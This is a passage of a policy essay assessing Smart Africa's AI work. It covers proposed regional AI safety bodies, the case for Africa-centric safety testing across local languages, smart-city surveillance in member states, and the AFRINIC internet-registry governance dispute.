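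The Blueprint does temper its optimism somewhat. It repeats a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double a country's growth rate by 2035, but it also cites research that found AI could hinder 58 of the UN's development targets while helping with 128. Okolo accepts that spending on power, networks and schools for the sake of AI could benefit people even if AI falls short of expectations.

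### The proposed safety group

The criticism that applies most directly to Smart Africa came before its Africa AI Council had any members. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a brief for the Brookings Institution in Washington, asked the Council to do two things:

1. **Convene a temporary working group.** African safety experts would advise the Council, work out a common regional position on AI risk and represent the continent at international meetings. The Council would host the group but leave it free to work with others.
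2. **Set up a permanent task force.** Its staff would check that AI systems in use met safety standards and study how the risks might play out in particular countries. As countries built their own safety bodies, the task force would turn into a forum where they shared results.

They argued that a regional body would be quicker and cheaper because it could pool the few available experts instead of waiting for every country to train its own. Plans for national AI governance often allowed a year or two, and many countries lacked the experts to move faster.

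Africapreneurs listed the Council's six working groups in December 2026, and none is named for safety. The call for nominations, published by iAfrica, assigned the governance group "regulation, standards, policy frameworks, and ethics", so safety testing could come under standards. No public evidence has surfaced that the group has taken up safety testing. It may be doing so privately, which would be more useful than having a safety group that never met. Smart Africa could settle this by publishing the group's agenda.

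An easy way to start would be a sprint of the new AI Leaders Collective on a question such as "Who should test AI systems before our hospitals use them?" The separate Africa Public Interest AI Council, which Njaaga described in October 2026, plans to advise governments on AI's risks to democracy.

### The Declaration's few words on safety

Segun, Adams and colleagues complained in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that the Africa Declaration, which Smart Africa signed, "mentioned little" about AI safety. The text published by AI Expo Africa supports their complaint. The signatories call for safeguards "to prevent harm", promise to teach citizens about AI's risks and endorse a scientific panel to encourage research on risks and opportunities. The word "safe" appears once, in the description of the investment fund. The signatories do not commit to testing AI systems, reporting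 accidents or creating a safety institute.

Segun and colleagues contrast this with the African Union's strategy, which calls for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security, which the Union has since appointed. The Declaration's signatories also promised to align their national policies with that strategy, so they indirectly accepted its safety provisions. Smart Africa could argue that it should handle development and leave safety to the Union. That would be reasonable if both organisations announced the arrangement and the Union had the staff to do its part.

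Few national governments were working on AI safety either. Segun and colleagues cite an index that found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by the state or anyone else, in only 11 of 41 African countries. Its researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, before most of the continent's AI strategies existed, so the figure is probably too low now.

### Why foreign safety tests are not enough

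Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that African governments should not leave testing to the American and Chinese companies that build the models, because a test designed for one setting can mislead in another. A medical chatbot may pass its tests in a well-staffed hospital, where somebody is likely to notice a bad answer, and still be dangerous in a clinic with one nurse and no power. Only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

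The definition of a disaster also needs adjusting. OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds for catastrophic harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues point out that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but around 150% of Kenya's. They propose a threshold of 5% of a country's own output, which for Kenya would be about $6.5 billion. To exclude ordinary accidents, they count only harm that develops quickly and would not have happened without advanced AI. For São Tomé and Príncipe the threshold would be about $40 million, and a developer in California seems unlikely to design a test around a loss that small.

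Ireri and colleagues offer an argument and a framework but ran no tests of their own. They also concede that Africa is unlikely to produce its own kinds of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Unfamiliar conditions there are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere, so foreign research on misalignment should be useful in Africa too.

Tests across languages support them more directly. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that a model rated 90% safe in English might fail 35% to 55% of the time in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Igala. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested 15 models, including eight filters built to block harmful content, and also found that English-centred tests overestimate safety in other languages. Mistakes can happen without anyone having bad intentions. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda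 Cannot See African Harms* cites a UN scientific panel's example of machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

Some testing with African participants has begun, but outsiders usually design it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined three projects and found that only one covered risks defined from African conditions, through Kenya's tasks on fraud and phishing. In another, Kenyans assessed answers in Kiswahili using instruments from Singapore.

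A cheaper approach may already be available. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, covering bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security. The partner in this work was FAIR Forward, the German aid programme that also supplied two of the Blueprint's editors. The method has been public since 2024, and Smart Africa could recommend it to members now. It would do little about structural risk, but it would give members a practical way to carry out the audits the Blueprint calls for.

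### Whether safety can wait

The main defence of putting development first is that poor countries have more urgent problems than AI risk. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, thinks Africa should not even be discussing AI while people lack electricity. On this view, AI safety can wait until countries have met basic needs, and a health minister with too few nurses has good reason to ignore a speculative danger decades away.

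Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the harms have already arrived. They point to disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, and add that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. Segun and colleagues supply most of the cases, which vary in quality:

- **Kenya.** They write that altered audio clips and automated accounts worsened ethnic tensions around the 2022 election. The source they cite is a BBC article about false claims over academic qualifications, which is weak support for so serious a charge. Iluobe and Selvan repeat the story on their authority.
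- **Ghana.** OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about the presidential election. This is good evidence of an attempt, but not that it changed any votes.
- **Ethiopia.** They blame deepfakes and AI-written hate speech for worsening the Tigray war. The BBC report they cite concerned Facebook's algorithms, an older kind of AI that decides which posts people see.

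Police in Uganda use facial recognition, so surveillance is a current concern too. The evidence shows that AI-related harm exists in Africa, but not that it compares with the harm from malaria or power cuts. Defenders of development-first policy are right about priorities if the choice really is between a safety institute and a hospital.

Work on AI risk is seldom a luxury. A working group of existing experts costs very little, and checking a medical chatbot before a thousand clinics rely on it is part of running a health service. The case for calling this work a luxury is weakest in the sectors the Blueprint puts first, such as health and farming, because bad advice there hurts the people development is supposed to help.

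The defence is stronger for structural risks. No African government can decide how companies in California or Beijing train their most powerful models, and Iluobe and Selvan accept that national parliaments cannot manage such risks alone. But that is a reason for countries to act through a larger body such as Smart Africa, which has 42 members. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the Council's working group to represent the region there, which would cost the alliance little more than travel and a few salaries.

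## State power, surveillance and who gets a say

Smart Africa is an alliance of governments, which can misuse AI just as companies can. Critics say that some African governments use technology against their own citizens, that Smart Africa's advice makes this easier, and that the alliance gives governments too much say. Evidence for one of these charges does not prove the others. For example, a government can buy surveillance cameras without using the Blueprint, and governments with good rights records can still dominate an organisation.

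### Surveillance in African cities

Members of the African Digital Rights Network recently studied "smart city" surveillance for the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre. They covered 11 countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Of these, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda helped to found Smart Africa. A typical system links thousands of street cameras to a command centre, where software recognises faces and reads number plates.

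Together the 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total must be higher, because governments often keep such spending secret. The researchers found no figures for two countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

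However, spending is a poor guide to repression. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, has one of the better rights records in Africa, yet its spending comes to roughly $350 per person, compared with about $2 in Nigeria.

Nyabiage reported in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that Chinese companies supplied equipment to all 11 countries. The main ones are Huawei, Hikvision and ZTE. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the IDS report and runs CIPESA, described the usual deal in the CIVICUS interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. The supplier provides cameras, software, training and support as one package, often paid for with a loan from a Chinese state-linked bank. The government then depends on the supplier for maintenance and upgrades, while parliament and the public rarely learn who can see the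 recordings. Firms from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sell surveillance technology in Africa.

The evidence of harm is less exact than the evidence of spending. Wakabi said the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after a protest is over. Inter Press Service reported only that government critics in Zimbabwe fear being targeted with the technology. In Mozambique, the cameras are reportedly in areas where the opposition is strong.

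Fear of surveillance is itself a harm if it keeps people away from a lawful protest, even if nobody is monitoring the cameras. But it is not evidence that a camera led to a particular arrest. Much of the press coverage repeats the institute's own summary, so that coverage does not independently confirm the report's findings.

The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. That does not prove that the cameras fail, but governments that spent $2 billion on public safety should be able to show some results. Tony Roberts, the other editor, accepts that the state may watch terrorists and the most serious criminals but objects to filming everybody else.

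Almost all of the 11 countries lack a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Wakabi said that none of them has a legal framework that can balance security against basic rights.

The researchers trace the systems to ministries, Chinese suppliers and Chinese banks, so their findings are good evidence against several member governments but not against Smart Africa.

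### The seven ministers' countries

The seven ministers on the Africa AI Council come from countries with middling to very poor rights records. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates countries each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, based on their political rights and civil liberties. The table gives the ratings from its 2025 edition, which was current when Smart Africa's board announced the Council that November.

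| Country | Freedom House, 2025 edition | In the IDS study? |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Not Free | Yes |
| Chad | Not Free | No |
| Kenya | Partly Free | Yes |
| Nigeria | Partly Free | Yes |
| Rwanda | Not Free | Yes |
| Togo | Partly Free | No |
| Zimbabwe | Not Free | Yes |

None of the seven countries was rated Free, but only about a fifth of African countries were, so a random seven would probably have included just one or two. Smart Africa could have chosen ministers from Free countries, such as Ghana. However, the ratings apply to whole countries and give little evidence of how an individual minister will use a seat on an advisory body.

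The IDS study did not cover Chad or Togo, so it does not rule out surveillance abuses there. In 2020 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group to target Togolese clergy and opposition figures. Phone spyware is a different technology from facial recognition cameras, but it serves some of the same purposes.

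The ratings matter most for judging which issues the Council is likely to avoid. Five of its seven ministers serve governments that have bought the surveillance systems in the IDS study, so recommending strict limits on those systems would mean criticising their own cabinets.

### What the Blueprint advises on personal data

To show that Smart Africa makes surveillance easier, a critic would have to show that its advice encourages it. The most likely evidence is the Blueprint's passage on "non-traditional data", meaning data collected for one purpose that could serve another. The Blueprint, by Sedola and colleagues, suggests using mobile phone metadata to learn the tastes of different demographic groups. It adds that governments can capture a population's movements and monitor its responses to pandemics, natural disasters and "destructive man-made occurrences". Its recommendations also advise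 using mobile and satellite data.

Phone metadata can include who called whom, when and through which mast, so it roughly records where each customer has been. A health ministry could use it to find out where people went after a flood, but a security ministry could also use it to find out who attended a protest, especially if it regarded the protest as a destructive man-made occurrence.

The Blueprint proposes no limits on police or intelligence use of such data, such as court orders, time limits on storage or an independent body to approve requests. Its health chapter says China used AI "to its advantage" against COVID-19 and includes restrictions on people's movement among the examples, without discussing what they meant for civil liberties. The Blueprint's only warning about "political abuse" attributes this to uninformed governance and overregulation, whereas the IDS researchers blame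 a lack of rules.

Against this, they call for data protection laws in every country that lacks one and for a common regulation across the region. They acknowledge that using data can undermine privacy even when the purpose is benign. They also say an organisation may reuse personal data for AI only where the new purpose resembles the original one. If governments followed this rule, they could not use a phone company's billing records to track protesters.

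The protection has two large gaps, however. Sedola and colleagues note that data protection principles do not apply to anonymised data, but location records can often identify people even after their names are removed. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of records for 1.5 million phone users and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who knows where a person lives and works, and where they spent two evenings, could probably find that person in the data.

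Data protection laws also commonly exempt national security, as Kenya's 2019 act does. A government can therefore pass exactly the law the Blueprint recommends and leave its intelligence service almost unaffected.

Enforcement is weak as well. In an article for CIPESA about African AI policy in general, Kimumwe counts 40 African countries with data protection laws. Only 16 have ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, which took nearly nine years to enter into force. Many national regulators lack secure funding and answer to political appointees instead of parliament, so although they may fine a careless bank, they are unlikely to act against the interior ministry.

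The charge that Smart Africa's advice enables surveillance is therefore only partly right. The alliance gave governments a reason to collect sensitive data and did not warn them about the most obvious abuse. But there is no sign that a member bought or used a surveillance system because of the Blueprint. Wakabi dates the spread of smart city systems to the past five to ten years, so some governments were buying them before Sedola and colleagues wrote the Blueprint.

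Smart Africa could easily repair the omission. The IDS researchers want laws that define what public cameras may be used for, limit how long suppliers can keep data and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. They also want independent oversight and a way for people to complain when a system misidentifies them. Smart Africa could include all of these measures in the model AI policy it began drafting in 2025.

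### Who has a seat

Governments come first in Smart Africa's structure. Its board has seats for companies and development partners alongside the heads of state, but allAfrica listed none for civil society groups. Civil society groups applied to join the Africa AI Council, but none of its eight independent members represents a human rights organisation, a trade union or a consumer group. The closest are an editor and the director of a project on African languages.

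Smart Africa is an alliance of states, so states can reasonably run it. The harder question is how it treats other people when it enters a field where they already have a say. A dispute over internet addresses offers some evidence.

### The dispute over Africa's internet addresses

Computers find one another on the internet using numbers called IP addresses. AFRINIC, a non-profit registry in Mauritius, allocates these addresses to networks in Africa and the Indian Ocean and records who holds them. Its members, mostly internet providers and other network operators, elect its board. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates internet names and numbers worldwide. Regional registries such as AFRINIC must meet a set of criteria known as ICP-2.

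AFRINIC's crisis began when it tried to take back the large number of addresses it had allocated to Cloud Innovation, a company that leased them to Chinese firms. Cloud Innovation fought this in the Mauritian courts, and the dispute paralysed the registry for about four years. An election in June 2025 was annulled, but members elected a new board that September.

Smart Africa stepped in during the paralysis. It signed an agreement with ICANN in 2024, and ICANN later committed $40,000 for it to write an Internet Governance Blueprint, which is a separate document from the AI Blueprint. That plan contained CAIGA, the Continental Africa Internet Governance Architecture. (Some critics expand the initials as the Council of African Internet Governance Authorities.)

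CAIGA would put AFRINIC under the supervision of a pan-African council. A board dominated by heads of state would choose the council, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology led by Milton Mueller. The group warns against reading too much into the details, since CAIGA was then little more than a set of slides. CircleID's *Governance or Capture?* summarises further features identified by Alice Munyua, a Kenyan who once chaired ICANN's committee of governments: members would pay to join, outsiders would draft AFRINIC's bylaws, and political endorsement could override the decisions of AFRINIC's own community.

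The override is the most serious allegation, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. In the CircleID article *When Neutrality Isn’t Neutral*, Amin Dayekh, a network engineer and AFRINIC critic, quotes the reform committee's report. The committee planned to present new bylaws at a meeting of AFRINIC's members, and wrote that "pending" their approval, the documents might go to a Smart Africa summit for endorsement by heads of state. "Pending" could mean "subject to", which would leave the final decision with the members, or "while awaiting", in which case heads of state could endorse the bylaws first and make the members' approval a formality.

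Smart Africa's consultation is easier to criticise. Dayekh shows that governments were discussing the plans around ICANN's meetings in the first half of 2025, when AFRINIC's members had seen no public draft. One agenda in June already listed "Agreement on the creation of CAIGA". Smart Africa emailed the members an invitation to an online consultation in August and, Dayekh writes, exposed all their email addresses. The mistake was embarrassing because Smart Africa advises governments on data protection.

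#### The critics and their disagreements

Munyua asks whether anyone would accept such a plan for the registries of Europe, North America or Asia. She objects to direct political control of a technical body, and to ICANN lending its name to a process that bypassed the people concerned. She does not oppose African digital sovereignty, and she accepts that governments should invest in infrastructure and coordinate policy.

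The Internet Governance Project rejects digital sovereignty altogether, on the grounds that addresses do not belong to territories. Its practical objection is that AFRINIC's members had just elected a board, which CAIGA would leave without real power while politicians argued over the registry. The group goes too far in claiming that the plan addresses none of the legal weaknesses behind the crisis. The committee's report, as Dayekh quotes it, proposes diplomatic immunities, which might well have stopped the lawsuits but might also have stopped a member with a genuine grievance from going to court.

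The critics also disagree about whether Smart Africa tried to gain control of the board in the September election. Munyua and Dayekh believe it did, but the Internet Governance Project thinks they are wrong. All but one of the candidates Smart Africa endorsed won seats, but an association of internet providers had endorsed almost the same list, and the candidate who lost was the one closest to Smart Africa. In a reply posted under the Internet Governance Project's article, someone who appears to be Dayekh objects that Smart Africa had privately circulated its preferred names in April. The similar lists don't show whether Smart Africa led opinion or followed it.

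#### What ICANN and Smart Africa answer

ICANN replied in a blog post on 18 November 2025 and a letter six days later, both of which CircleID quotes. It said it had given financial and administrative support but "did not endorse, own, or take responsibility for" the plan or for CAIGA. It also said it had not expected a new way of governing AFRINIC when it signed the agreements. It was not clear to ICANN that CAIGA met the ICP-2 criteria, and it left that judgement to the internet community.

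The reply is consistent but somewhat awkward, because ICANN itself describes CAIGA in its letter as embedded in the document it helped fund with $40,000. The sum was small, and the appearance of ICANN's support was probably worth more to Smart Africa than the money.

Smart Africa's case rests on sovereignty and on AFRINIC's failure. In its slides, it calls for "sovereign management of IP addresses", and one of its defenders, Emmanuel Vitus, credits it with saving the registry by getting involved in the election. The Internet Governance Project also attributes to Koné a speech welcoming Smart Africa's effort "to bring the government to the forefront of Internet governance". That attribution may be mistaken, because Koné is Smart Africa's director general and the speaker applauds the organization as an outsider would.

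There is a reasonable case for some government involvement. A registry that cannot function is a problem for the whole continent, and network operators answer only to their customers and owners. An elected president can claim to speak for more people than the operators can, though this claim is weaker for a board that also includes leaders who took power in coups.

CAIGA was still a proposal at the end of 2025. AFRINIC had an elected board, ICANN had distanced itself from the plan, and the agendas for ICANN's autumn meeting and Smart Africa's Conakry summit presented it as work in progress.

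#### How far the comparison with AI goes

The dispute is evidence that, on one occasion, Smart Africa took its plans to regulators and governments long before it took them to the people the plans would affect. Critics of its AI work can fairly ask whether it is doing the same with the model AI policy, which it has not published.

But the comparison between the two fields is limited. AFRINIC had an elected board that CAIGA would have subordinated, while African AI policy has no such body for governments to push aside. The Africa AI Council can only advise. Governments also have a stronger claim to lead on AI because they are responsible for regulating hospitals, police forces and employers. The AFRINIC dispute is a reason to ask for drafts early, but it is weak evidence of a plan to take control of AI policy.

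### The Africa Public Interest AI Council

The Africa Public Interest AI Council, launched in October 2026, may give other people more of a say. Its members include the Kenyan investigative journalist John-Allan Namu, and press coverage associates it with the Samawati Collective. According to Njaaga, the council plans to advise governments on AI rules, public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks to democracy and inclusion. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) connects its launch to Kenya's 2027 election.

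It is unclear whether the new council's founders meant it as an answer to Smart Africa. People may compare the two because their names are similar and because none of the six working groups of Smart Africa's Council is named for democracy or public participation. The new council could equally be a response to national governments, which write most of the rules and buy the cameras.

Kenya will be an early test for both. Its government is the third-largest known spender in the IDS study, and its technology minister sits on Smart Africa's Council. That minister will be well placed to get an answer if the new council asks, before the vote, who may search footage from Nairobi's cameras and for what purpose.
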